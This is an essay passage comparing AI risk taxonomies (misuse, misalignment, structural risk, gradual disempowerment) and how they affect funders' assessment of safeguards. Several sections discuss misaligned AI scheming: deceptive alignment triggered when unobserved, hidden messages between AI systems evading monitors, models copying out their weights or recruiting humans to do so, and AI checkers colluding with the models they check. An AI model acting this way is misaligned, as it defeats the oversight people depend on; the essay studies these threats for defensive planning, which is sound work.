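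Grace's example is even harder to sort by intention. Bob can buy an AI system to plan strategy for his business, which will thrive if he does and struggle if he doesn't. He suspects that if everyone does this, AI systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway. Eventually the systems spend all the resources in the universe on keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful. Grace notes that the systems' strange aims won out, which sounds like misalignment, but also that people like Bob knowingly chose this future, which sounds like misuse. For the legislators who left the decision to Bob, it may have been an accident. The outcome depended on both Bob's choice and the systems' aims, and Grace thinks an economy could easily produce such cases. Richard Ngo has since proposed merging misuse and misalignment.

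Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) sorts risks by accountability instead, according to whose actions lead to the risk, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. These distinctions form a decision tree that ends in six types of risk. In five of them, someone identifiable created the technology, and harm followed because its effects were larger or worse than expected, because the creators did not care, or because criminals or states turned it into a weapon. The remaining type, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm for which no single institution is mainly responsible, and Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe when discussing it. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.

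This gives a test for which harms count as structural, so structural risk could in principle be assigned a share of the total risk. But the test excludes much of what interested Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Uber was responsible for its own car, so the crash would not count as diffusion of responsibility, however much competition contributed to it. The tree also doesn't keep causes separate. Critch and Russell observe that indifferent creators, which are a separate type in the tree, make several other types more likely.

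They don't claim to have found the one correct division. They write that a taxonomy based on whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case but be useless, and that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. Diffusion of responsibility meets this standard fairly well because it points to the need for an institution that monitors how algorithms interact worldwide, which audits of individual companies would not do.

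### Respirators and an agreement between developers

If structural risk is a separate category, respirators cover two of the three categories, because they don't protect against the flood of AI-generated content. If structure is only a way of looking at every harm, that category disappears and respirators appear to cover all the remaining ones.

The funder still has to put the flood in a category, however. Suppose the funder calls it misuse, because the publishers know what they are doing. Respirators then remove 0.36 of the misuse risk and 0.30 of the misalignment risk. At the example's threshold of 0.25, they cover both categories, and their worst-category score rises from 0 to 0.30. If the funder instead widens misalignment to include the flood and every other harm that nobody intended, respirators remove only 0.18 of that category and cover one of the two. Their weighted reduction is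 0.34 however the flood is classified. So respirators lose nothing on the perspective reading only if the funder puts the flood in a category where they still meet the threshold, or overlooks it.

An agreement between AI developers is a different case. Suppose the leading companies bind themselves to the same period of safety testing before each release, so that none loses customers by being careful. A funder who sees competition as a structural problem might credit the agreement only in the structural row, while a funder who asks about incentives in every row might fill in the column on the right. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

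| Scenario | Share of risk | Removed, structural row only | Removed, every row considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist helped by AI | 0.40 | 0 | 0.1 |
| State weapons programme | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned AI, commercial suppliers | 0.20 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Misaligned AI, own facilities | 0.10 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Structural harm, no attack | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weighted reduction | | 0.06 | 0.19 |

When the scenarios are divided by source, the agreement covers 1 of 3 categories for the first funder and 2 of 3 for the second. The weighted reduction is also three times as large for the second funder. Regrouping scenarios cannot change that figure, so the difference comes from the entries themselves. The first funder entered zeros for misuse and misalignment because they seemed to have their own remedies, but those zeros may be wrong. Here, treating structural risk as a category has distorted the estimates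 as well as the count, and treating it as a view of every harm helps to correct them.

Some overviews use both readings. Grey and Segerie have a category for systemic risks but list race dynamics separately, as an amplifier that works independently of any particular capability or failure. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated competitive dynamics as a separate risk, but one of them also called competition a major factor in suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, because companies want systems that keep people talking. A funder who added the rating for competition to the ratings for the harms it drives would count some deaths twice.

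Incentives can be examined in every row, but their effect may be small in all of them. The evidence that competition makes developers less careful is reasonable but mostly indirect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews formal models of such races. In one, by Armstrong and colleagues, the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms face a common risk of disaster. They race perpetually if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. The paper's own model splits the pressure to race into impatience, the harm a disaster would do to others, and the contest for the prize, so an agreement that removed only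 the contest would leave the other two.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' unsafe choices depended on their opponents' behaviour, their own position in the race and momentum from the first round. These findings came from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered, and the race was short, with risks that fell on the players and not on society. If falling behind also leads real companies to act less safely, the terms of an agreement would matter as much as whether one exists, because an agreement that kept trailing companies behind could make them less careful.

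### Gradual disempowerment

The best case for a separate structural category is a scenario that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order. If AI systems come to do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, economies and states will no longer need people. Governments that live on oil revenue can already depend less on their citizens.

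Competition drives the change. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Attempts to fix one area can weaken another. For example, if the state supports people who no longer earn wages, they depend on a government that no longer relies on their taxes. People might eventually be unable to influence events or even get what they need to live. This can happen without an attacker, even if every AI system follows its instructions.

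The scenario passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because a single company that kept its human managers would lose its place to another. It also calls for different remedies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation, and building faster and more representative democratic processes, though they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Respirators would not help, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. A funder who sorted risks only into misuse and misalignment could cover both categories well and still do nothing about this route to catastrophe.

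Tom Davidson's reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, treats gradual disempowerment as a useful lens on misalignment and the concentration of power, rather than as an important risk in its own right. He argues that when wages vanish, people who own capital will still receive income, and AI systems can invest it for them. The few dozen people who control the leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and then coordinate to prevent it. Without misalignment, a small group would therefore probably hold extreme power, and Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than this outcome or a catastrophe from misalignment.

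One of Kulveit's co-authors, commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that good advisers would be enough. If several states in an arms race each had a superhuman diplomat, the diplomats might stop the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first. The co-author is unsure which would happen and thinks it depends on whether collective action gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together, a question nobody has evidence on yet.

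Part of the dispute is about the word "misalignment". In Davidson's own attempt at a stronger version of the scenario, companies sell AI systems that flatter and subtly manipulate their customers, who increasingly prefer not to hear the truth. If misalignment means pursuing aims the developers did not intend, these systems may be aligned, which would make the harm structural. They are misaligned if an aligned system must also serve its users' real interests. Under either definition, alignment training can be credited with preventing the harm only if it aims at those interests.

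Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, instead disputes the scenario's plausibility. Jedlička objects that it includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. History suggests that people would organise, fight back and change course. The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not coordinate to stop the process. But they explain why resistance might fail without tracing how it would unfold. If Jedlička is right, the scenario should be assigned a smaller share of the risk, but that is no reason to merge it with another category.

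*The Veto Variable* (2026) raises a problem with defining structural risk by its outcome. It argues that a single AI system, with no competitors and no misaligned final goal, could rationally bring about the same outcome, in which people keep nominal authority but lose real influence. An agreement between developers might slow the competitive route to that outcome, but it would not change the reasoning of a system that had no rivals.

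## Google DeepMind's categories, chosen by the type of countermeasure

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan for Google DeepMind because each one tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't supply alone. The debate over what structural risk is has little to do with this choice. They group the other risks on the same practical basis, putting together the pathways to harm that similar countermeasures would address.

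### Four areas and their drivers

For each of the four areas, the plan names a "key driver of risk".

| Area | Driver | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | Keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them |
| Misalignment | The AI system is an adversary | Train the system to pursue the intended aims, and limit the damage if that fails |
| Mistakes | The real world is complex | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release |
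| Structural risks | Incentives, culture and so on | None proposed |

Shah and colleagues group risks into areas by the type of countermeasure needed rather than by the kind of harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. They chose this grouping because they were looking for countermeasures, and in their view handling a hostile person differs greatly from handling a hostile AI system. A scenario that mixes two areas should get the countermeasures of both. They leave measures aimed at the mixture itself to future work.

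The line between misalignment and mistakes falls roughly where the proposed remedy for misalignment stops working. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it causes harm for reasons that lie in the system or its training, where someone could in principle find them. If the reasons lie in the system's surroundings, they call the harm a mistake. For instance, a system might joke about death with a user without having been told that the user is at a funeral. Their remedy for misalignment is for overseers to know everything the system "knew" when it produced an output, and to approve only what they would endorse with that knowledge. This can't catch a harm that the system had no way to foresee, such as a new compound with unexpected destructive properties, and they class that case as a mistake.

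Structural risk fits badly into a scheme that groups risks by remedy, because nearly every risk in the category needs a different remedy. The plan's examples range from AI companions that distract people from real relationships to surveillance that helps dictatorships last. A measure that completely solved one of these would probably still remove only a small part of the total risk, so almost anything a funder could buy will fail to cover the category.

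The definition of misuse also leaves a gap. It covers only harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. A government that trains its own model to design weapons is both developer and user, so its actions don't count as misuse, and they don't fit well in the other three areas either. The gap is natural in a company's plan, because a developer who wants the harm won't apply the countermeasures, but a funder outside the company still has to worry about such a government.

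### Narrow by construction

If someone sorted scenarios so that no two categories shared a countermeasure, each countermeasure would cover exactly one category. Calling a countermeasure narrow would then only restate how the categories were chosen.

Grouping the five scenarios of the worked example by how well respirators work shows a milder form of this. One category contains the terrorist, the state programme and the misaligned AI that buys from commercial suppliers, since respirators remove 40 or 50 per cent of the risk in each. The other contains the misaligned AI with its own facilities and the structural harm. Respirators remove 47 per cent of the risk in the first category and 3 per cent in the second, so at the threshold of 25 per cent they cover one of the two categories.

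When the same scenarios were sorted by source, respirators covered two of three categories and alignment training only one. Sorting by source also groups the scenarios by how well alignment training works on them, since its effectiveness is zero for misuse, 0.6 for misalignment and 0.1 for structural harm. In this example at least, an intervention looks narrow when the categories closely match differences in how well it works, and may look broader when they match something else.

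This can distort comparisons between measures of different kinds. Shah and colleagues chose their four areas according to what a developer can do to a model and its users. They separated misuse from misalignment because the two call for different measures of that kind. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore counts towards only one of them. A funder who counted the areas each measure helps with would give respirators two and refusal training one. Part of that gap is real, since respirators work whoever the attacker is. The rest arises because Shah and colleagues designed the list to separate measures like refusal training and had no reason to consider respirators.

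Shah and colleagues separated the areas because they expected the countermeasures to differ. When the same countermeasure appears under two headings, that is better evidence of breadth than two appearances on a list sorted by, say, where the danger originates. It's still modest evidence, because they never claimed a clean separation and because the same name can refer to measures that do different things.

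### Which countermeasures recur

The plan proposes to counter misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests and withstand jailbreaks. It also covers trying to remove dangerous capabilities from a model, monitoring users, vetting customers, protecting the weights from theft, and helping society prepare for attacks.

DeepMind's plan relies first on training to prevent misalignment. In amplified oversight, AI systems help a person judge work that is too difficult to judge alone. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers, so that the person notices an error they would have missed. Robust training covers a wider range of situations, so that good behaviour carries over to new ones. The plan also adds general safeguards around the model, such as monitoring and limits on its access, in case training fails.

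| Countermeasure | Under misuse | Under misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | No |
| Removing dangerous capabilities | Yes | No |
| Preparing society for attacks | Yes | No |
| Amplified oversight | No | Yes |
| Robust training | No | Yes |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| Access restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes |

Most of the countermeasures that recur across categories work outside the model or measure it, while most of those that don't recur change how the model behaves. Richard Ngo, who wants to merge the two areas, thinks their technical work overlaps more than such lists suggest.

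The "No" entries are somewhat doubtful, because the same technique can appear in the table under different names. Refusal training is not listed under misalignment, but the basic defence against jailbreaks is adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Robust training uses the same loop. Shah and colleagues cite the same 2024 work in both places. That work uses a version of the loop that searches over a model's internal activations instead of its inputs.

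Preparing society is a similar case. One example under misuse is testing wastewater for genetic sequences that are multiplying fast, which could reveal a new pathogen early. The test works the same way whether a terrorist or an AI system released the pathogen. It appears under misuse because Shah and colleagues were discussing misuse at the time, so its placement is a poor guide to which attackers it can work against.

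### Is monitoring one piece of work or two?

For monitoring users, Shah and colleagues describe small classifiers that can read a model's internal activations cheaply and quickly, separate language models that can score a conversation for signs of harm, and human reviewers who can look at whatever remains unclear. Every case gets a cheap check and only doubtful ones go on to an expensive one, which saves money. They recommend much the same arrangement for monitoring a model's own behavior, so one team could probably build much of the tooling for both.

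Users and misaligned models would evade monitoring in different ways. A user can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, or lend a vetted account to someone else. Shah and colleagues look to banking for remedies, such as proof of identity and alerts for sudden changes in activity. When bank customers in the United States began splitting transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime. None of these measures carries over to a misaligned model, which has no identity documents to check and would not be deterred by prison.

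Whether a funder should count monitoring as one intervention or two depends on the cost of extending it from users to the model. Suppose a company has spent $10 million on monitoring its users. If another $2 million would make the system work about as well on the model itself, monitoring is close to a single intervention with two uses. If the extension costs $9 million, the funder should list the two systems separately, even though they share a name. In either case, a system that watches only users shouldn't get credit for addressing misalignment just because the word "monitoring" appears under both headings.

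Protecting model weights from theft comes closer to being a single measure against both misuse and AI research risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out when the company will apply which protections, states in a footnote that deployment safeguards differ between the two because different deployments could lead to severe harm, but that protecting the weights generally helps with both. A thief who has the weights can strip out the safeguards the developer trained in, and protecting the weights also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out. However, the company grades its security on a RAND scale that it admits wasn't designed for AI research risks.

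### The same measures on other lists

Other companies divide the risks differently, as does Google DeepMind in its own framework, which has four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research together with misalignment.

The framework sets thresholds, called "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody added safeguards, and recommends a level of security for each. It recommends much higher security for a model that can fully automate the work of any of the company's AI research teams than for one that can substantially help with cyberattacks.

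In April 2026, version 3.1 of the framework combined its misalignment domain, which had been labeled exploratory, with its domain for machine learning research, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI development. A measure that helps with both now applies to one domain instead of two, although the measure itself has not changed.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds instead. One covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that could help a well-funded team make new ones. The other two cover misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI.

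The next table shows the number of categories for which each document lists a measure. This is a looser test than whether the measure removes a quarter of the risk, but it is the only one we can apply using the documents.

| Measure | Shah and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model from answering harmful requests | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Alignment training | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
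| Monitoring | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Refusals cover as many of Shah and colleagues' areas as alignment training does. In Google DeepMind's framework, refusals cover four domains, because the framework splits misuse into three and also asks for protection against large-scale misuse in the remaining domain. Someone at the company could therefore cite an official document to call refusal training either its narrowest safeguard or one of its most robust.

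Anthropic's policy recommends similar measures at its two weapons thresholds, but to a higher standard at the one for well-funded teams, who would be better at jailbreaking a model or stealing its weights. A filter that stops an undergraduate may do little against a team with millions of dollars. If we only count the categories a measure applies to, the filter is credited with both unless someone checks how strong it is.

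The policy also covers some of what Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse leaves out. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. It also plans to search a single set of internal records for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems", which is a clear example of one piece of work with two uses. But the policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, so a measure that helps only with those would score nothing.

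Anthropic's table has no row for competition between developers either, though competition affects every row. For each threshold, one column lists what the company plans to do itself, and another lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This comes close to treating structural risk as a way of looking at every harm.

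OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability must meet five criteria to be tracked, one of which is that people can measure the danger. This criterion probably excludes slow and diffuse harms such as gradual disempowerment, however serious they are.

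OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats misalignment as something to safeguard against, not as one of its three categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, points out that only the cyber category triggers those safeguards. A misaligned model might do harm in any of the three areas, but someone counting by category would find the safeguards relevant to only one, because the count reflects which test results oblige OpenAI to act.

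The framework was still in force in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document to show how its practices match Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capability.

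The EU code lists four systemic risks that companies must assess if they sign its safety chapter: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google DeepMind's list is nearly the same, but has AI research and misalignment in place of loss of control. The code's purpose is legal, and a common list lets a regulator check that no signatory has skipped a major risk and compare companies' assessments more easily. The list gives little indication of which defences serve several risks at once. Measures against competition between developers have no obvious place on it, although signatories must also look for risks beyond the four.

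A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, sorts by countermeasure instead, using five types: limits on capability, behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, access control, and support for defenders outside the company. This makes it easy to see overlaps that Shah and colleagues' headings hide. Behavioural alignment, for example, includes both refusing a user's harmful request and keeping appropriate goals when a model acts alone. The report describes limits on capability as protection against both people who want help with harm and models that might pursue it themselves, whereas Shah and colleagues discuss these limits under misuse. However, the report leaves out organisational security, one of the best candidates for a measure that works against several threats.

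### Made for assigning work

The companies' categories are still useful, because a developer has to decide who does what and by when, and a list of risks paired with countermeasures is good for that. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post whose author developed the idea of such policies with the evaluation organisation METR, explains that the original aim was to create "forcing functions". If a company has declared that a model with a certain capability is unsafe to train without certain protections, its staff have a strong reason to get those protections ready in time. A single category for any capable adversary would be much less useful here, because staff couldn't tell from it whether preparing for a threshold was the job of the people who vet customers or the people who train the model.

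Using the same list to rank interventions causes problems, partly because of what the companies are trying to measure. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. That is reasonable for a company judging its own product, but a funder wants to know how much an intervention lowers total risk. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if one developer adds safeguards and others don't, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. Refusal training might therefore stop nine in ten harmful requests to one company's model yet remove almost none of the risk from terrorists. Respirators don't have this weakness, because an attacker can't get around them by switching models.

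The lists also omit each threat model's share of the total risk, which is needed to calculate the weighted reduction. Anthropic comes closest to providing these shares. Its policy requires regular reports that assess how much risk remains from each threat model after safeguards, along with an overall assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as a separate threat model and breaks the argument into numbered claims, so a critic can identify which step they reject. But the claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These phrases may be as precise as the evidence allows, but a funder can't multiply them by the fraction of risk that an intervention removes.

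## Richard Ngo's proposal to merge misuse and misalignment

Google DeepMind separates hostile people from hostile AI systems because it expects them to need different countermeasures. Richard Ngo's *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a short talk based on research he did at OpenAI, makes the opposite case. Ngo noticed that the other speakers disagreed about whether there were three or four types of AI risk, but all included misuse and misalignment. As a provocation, he suggested dropping that distinction.

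Merging misuse and misalignment reduces the number of threat models that an intervention addresses if it was previously counted as addressing both. But Ngo also wants to distinguish small attackers from large ones, which changes the counts again.

### From tools to agents

When an AI system is only a tool, the person misusing it does much of the harmful work. But misusing an agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, mostly consists of telling it to do something. Ngo argues that what follows looks much as it would if the system had chosen the harmful aim itself. Misuse and misalignment differ in how they begin, and he doubts that this is the best basis for dividing threat models.

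Suppose one AI agent breaks into a hospital's network because a criminal told it to, and another does so on its own to get money for renting more computers. Both look for a weak password, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. Backups help both hospitals equally.

How each case begins still matters for safeguards that act at that point. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might stop the criminal, but it wouldn't stop the second agent, because nobody sends that agent a harmful request.

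Suppose criminals start such attacks a times a year and misaligned systems start them b times a year. Each attack succeeds with probability p and does harm h. Multiplying these together, as Murray and colleagues do, gives a total risk of

aph + bph = (a + b)ph

Backups that halve h remove half the total risk, whatever a and b are. Refusal training that halves a removes a fraction a / (2(a + b)) of the total. That fraction is almost half if criminals start nearly all the attacks, and almost zero if misaligned systems do.

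Merging the categories therefore has no downside for measures like backups, as long as p and h are the same for both attackers. It even spares a funder from estimating how much of the risk comes from misaligned AI, which is one of the most disputed numbers in the field. But p and h may differ between the attackers. A misaligned system might be more patient than a criminal, for example, or might aim to shut the hospital down rather than collect the ransom.

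### How much technical work overlaps

Ngo expects researchers to object that they need the distinction to make sure their work prevents misalignment in particular. He replies that anyone who tried very hard to prevent misuse would do much of the same work, and he gives three pairs of problems as examples.

Ngo thinks, for example, that monitoring what users do and monitoring what AI systems do would share much of the same infrastructure. This is plausible, but the savings depend on how much it costs to extend a monitoring system from users to models.

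Another pair is backdoors and deceptive alignment. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a model to make it behave harmfully when given a particular input, such as an odd phrase. A deceptively aligned model behaves well for a time, then starts to pursue something different. In both cases some set of inputs radically changes what the model does, and researchers want to know whether such inputs exist before anyone supplies them.

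The overlap is smaller for prevention than for detection. Somebody has to plant a backdoor, so a developer can vet its training data and staff to prevent one. Deceptive alignment, if it arises, comes from training itself, and its trigger may be as general as evidence that nobody is watching.

The remaining pair is jailbreaks and steganography (hiding a message inside something that looks innocent). Ngo treats both as the problem of whether an input can get an AI system to do something bad. A person usually supplies the input in a jailbreak, while another AI system supplies it in steganography.

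Jailbreaks and hidden messages between AI systems are the weakest of the three pairs. Developers can train a model to resist jailbreaks, but two AI systems that exchange hidden messages may be cooperating, and a model with that training would still read a message it was looking for. Paraphrasing everything one system sends to another might destroy the hidden content but would do little about a user who asks for something harmful in plain words.

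The pairs therefore support a limited merger of misuse and misalignment. Researchers working on the two problems can share most of their tools for detecting bad behaviour, but fewer of their tools for removing its cause.

### Terrorists, states and open models

Ngo thinks the old categories group together threats that need opposite policy responses. His example is biological weapons, which many people discuss as a danger of releasing open models (models whose weights anyone can download). If the attackers are terrorists, an open model could give them help they could not get elsewhere, which is a reason to restrict such models.

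But military programmes have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. Ngo expects states to have powerful AI and use it for offence whether or not anyone publishes it. If so, open models might mostly help defenders, and someone worried about states might want more open models.

Suppose a law against open models cuts terrorist risk by 30% but raises state risk by 20%, because defenders lose useful tools. In the worked example, terrorist risk is 0.40 of all risk and state risk is 0.10, so the law removes 0.12 and adds 0.02, for a net reduction of 0.10. If the shares were reversed, it would remove 0.03 and add 0.08, raising the total by 0.05. A funder who used a single category for misuse, and recorded only that the law "helps with misuse", would miss the possibility that it increases total risk.

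Ngo's argument about states is open to question. Defenders can often use closed models too, as long as the company that runs them doesn't block legitimate biology work. Some states, such as small countries with no AI industry, could also gain as much from an open model as a terrorist group would. Even so, the example shows that the policies needed against two human attackers can differ more than those needed against a human and an AI system.

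Ngo makes the same point about misaligned AI by comparing three settings. If the system is on a server in the Bahamas, the police could raid the building. If it is on the servers of a company that has released it to a million people, the company could switch it off, though many customers might have come to rely on it. If a major military uses it widely, the military might be unable to switch it off without disarming itself.

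### Misaligned coalitions

Ngo proposes replacing misuse and misalignment with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations are examples. The humans or the AI systems might be in charge, and perhaps nobody would know which. Ngo thinks that who is in charge doesn't matter for most technical and policy work.

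Merging misuse and misalignment handles mixed cases well. If a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights, nobody has to classify the case as one or the other, or add a category for the mixture.

Ngo hasn't finished classifying coalitions, but he notes that they range from small to large. People who fear small coalitions worry about AI spreading to too many people, while those who fear large ones worry about it being concentrated among too few. He suspects that these worries divide Democrats from Republicans in the United States, and he doesn't want AI safety to split along party lines.

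Ngo's proposal sorts threats by the attacker's size instead of its nature. In the worked example, the terrorist and the misaligned AI that buys from commercial suppliers would probably count as small, and the state programme and the misaligned AI with its own facilities as large. The biosecurity specialist made the same groups by asking where attackers get their materials. DNA synthesis screening removes 0.47 of the risk from small attackers and none of the risk from large ones. It therefore covers one category of three, down from two when the scenarios were sorted by the attacker's nature, although its weighted reduction stays at 0.28. Respirators still cover two categories, so sorting by size reveals a weakness in screening that sorting by nature had hidden.

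The definition also excludes accidents and structural harm, since nobody in those cases is trying to grab power. People will also disagree about what counts as "illegitimate", and therefore about what belongs on the list. For example, a government that uses AI to watch its critics may be acting within its own laws.

AI companies have mostly kept the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which assessed the risk of its models taking harmful actions on their own, left out threat models in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central role. This is a sensible way to keep a report manageable, but a report like this and one about misuse could easily both miss a danger that comes from a person and an AI system working together.

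### What a defence relies on

A category for any capable adversary, human or AI, goes further than Ngo's proposal because it also ignores size. Such a category is safe to use for a particular defence if everything the defence relies on is true of every attacker in the category. Five things defences often rely on are that the attacker can be deterred, needs suppliers, is vulnerable to its own weapon, lacks authorised access, and has no control over the defenders' tools. The entries in this table are rough judgments.

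| What the defence relies on | Terrorist group | State programme | Developer's own leaders | Misaligned AI on a rented server | Misaligned AI inside its developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker fears punishment | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Attacker needs outside suppliers | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Weapon could hurt the attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly |
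| Attacker lacks authorised access | Yes | Usually | No | Yes | No |
| Attacker can't control the defenders' tools | Yes | Usually | No | Yes | Unclear |

Whether the attacker is human matters most for punishment. Courts can jail a terrorist or an executive, and states can threaten other states with retaliation. People could threaten to shut down an AI system, but nobody knows whether the threat would restrain it or give it a reason to act sooner.

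It also matters for weapons that endanger their users. A contagious disease could kill the people who release it, which probably deters most people who might otherwise use one. An AI system can't catch a disease, although it might still need people to run power stations and chip factories.

For the other three properties, the attacker's position matters more than whether it is a human or an AI. A terrorist and a misaligned AI on a rented server both have to buy DNA, so a supplier that checks its orders can obstruct either. A developer's chief executive and an AI system the developer uses for its own research both have valid passwords, so requiring a password stops neither.

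Control of the defenders' tools matters especially when AI systems do the monitoring. If a company uses copies of one model to check each other's work and that model is misaligned, the checker may share the aims of the copy it is checking. A chief executive could also compromise the checker by ordering staff to change its instructions, while an outsider with stolen customer accounts could not compromise it in either way.

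So the merger works for some defences but not others, and you can usually tell which from what the defence relies on. Respirators rely on none of these five properties, and the biological case for them rests on other constraints that human and AI attackers share.

A single category can also lead people to assume that all adversaries are equally skilled. In the worked example, screening removes 0.35 of the risk from all adversaries together, because most of that risk comes from attackers who need suppliers. But someone who hears "capable adversary" may picture only the most capable attacker, one that would build its own laboratory and never place an order, and screening looks useless against that attacker.

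### Attackers who run the company

Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the word "misuse" covers two fundamentally different threats. In one, weak actors gain the ability to do great harm. The usual example is a terrorist group that uses AI to make a biological weapon it could not otherwise have made. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make such weapons without AI and failed. In the other, already powerful people gain far more power over everyone else. A head of government might use AI to stage a coup and then keep power through surveillance, or the chief executive of an AI company might try to become a dictator.

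A developer can address the first threat by training models to refuse dangerous requests, or by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. Those measures don't stop the company's leaders, who decide how to train the model. Protecting the weights from thieves doesn't stop them either, because they don't need to steal the weights. Shlegeris suggests other remedies, such as security against insiders and transparency that keeps a small group from seizing power unnoticed.

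He also warns that people who work only on the first threat may talk as if they were addressing both. Counting the categories an intervention addresses encourages this, because refusal training gets full credit for "misuse" even if most of the danger there comes from people who can order a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

One reply to Shlegeris is that refusals could still help against a chief executive. If the ordinary model refuses to assist with a coup, the conspirators need a special version without refusals, and the company can limit who gets access to it. Refusals would then be one part of a defence that also needs access rules and staff to enforce them. The same reply concedes that much of the danger may come from powerful people doing what they normally do, such as watching dissidents, which refusals and insider security would do little to prevent. Another reply points out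 that these remedies don't address a government that openly takes control of the technology using its existing powers.

Shlegeris and Ngo agree that the size of the attacker matters. Some later lists of AI risks reflect this but don't merge misuse and misalignment as Ngo proposes. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) has separate families of scenarios for misuse, misalignment and the concentration of power among a few people, and notes that these families can overlap.

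Insider threats may be the strongest example in favour of Ngo's merger, although he doesn't include them among his technical pairs. A dishonest executive and a misaligned AI system inside the same company can both use access they were given. Requiring two people to approve any change to a model's training could stop either, as could keeping activity logs that nobody inside the company can edit. The useful category here is anyone or anything with authorised access, which includes cases of both misuse and misalignment.

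### Capabilities-based planning at the Pentagon

American military planners have already tried to define adversaries by what they can do. In the foreword to its 2001 *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, the U.S. Department of Defense announced a move from "threat-based" to "capabilities-based" planning, which would focus on "how an adversary might fight" more than on who it was or where the war took place. According to the strategy chapter, the department made this change because it could not know which country or group would threaten American interests decades later, but thought it could anticipate what such an adversary might be able to do. An official quoted in DVIDS's *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says* called lists of potential enemies immaterial and mentioned terrorism, missile attacks and cyberwarfare as dangers to plan for instead.

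The older method had weaknesses. According to *Bad Idea*, a 2017 article from CSIS, a Washington research institute, planners in the 1990s commonly used two scenarios, a North Korean invasion of the South and an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Neither happened in the years that followed. Instead, the United States invaded Iraq, and its forces spent much of their time fighting insurgents.

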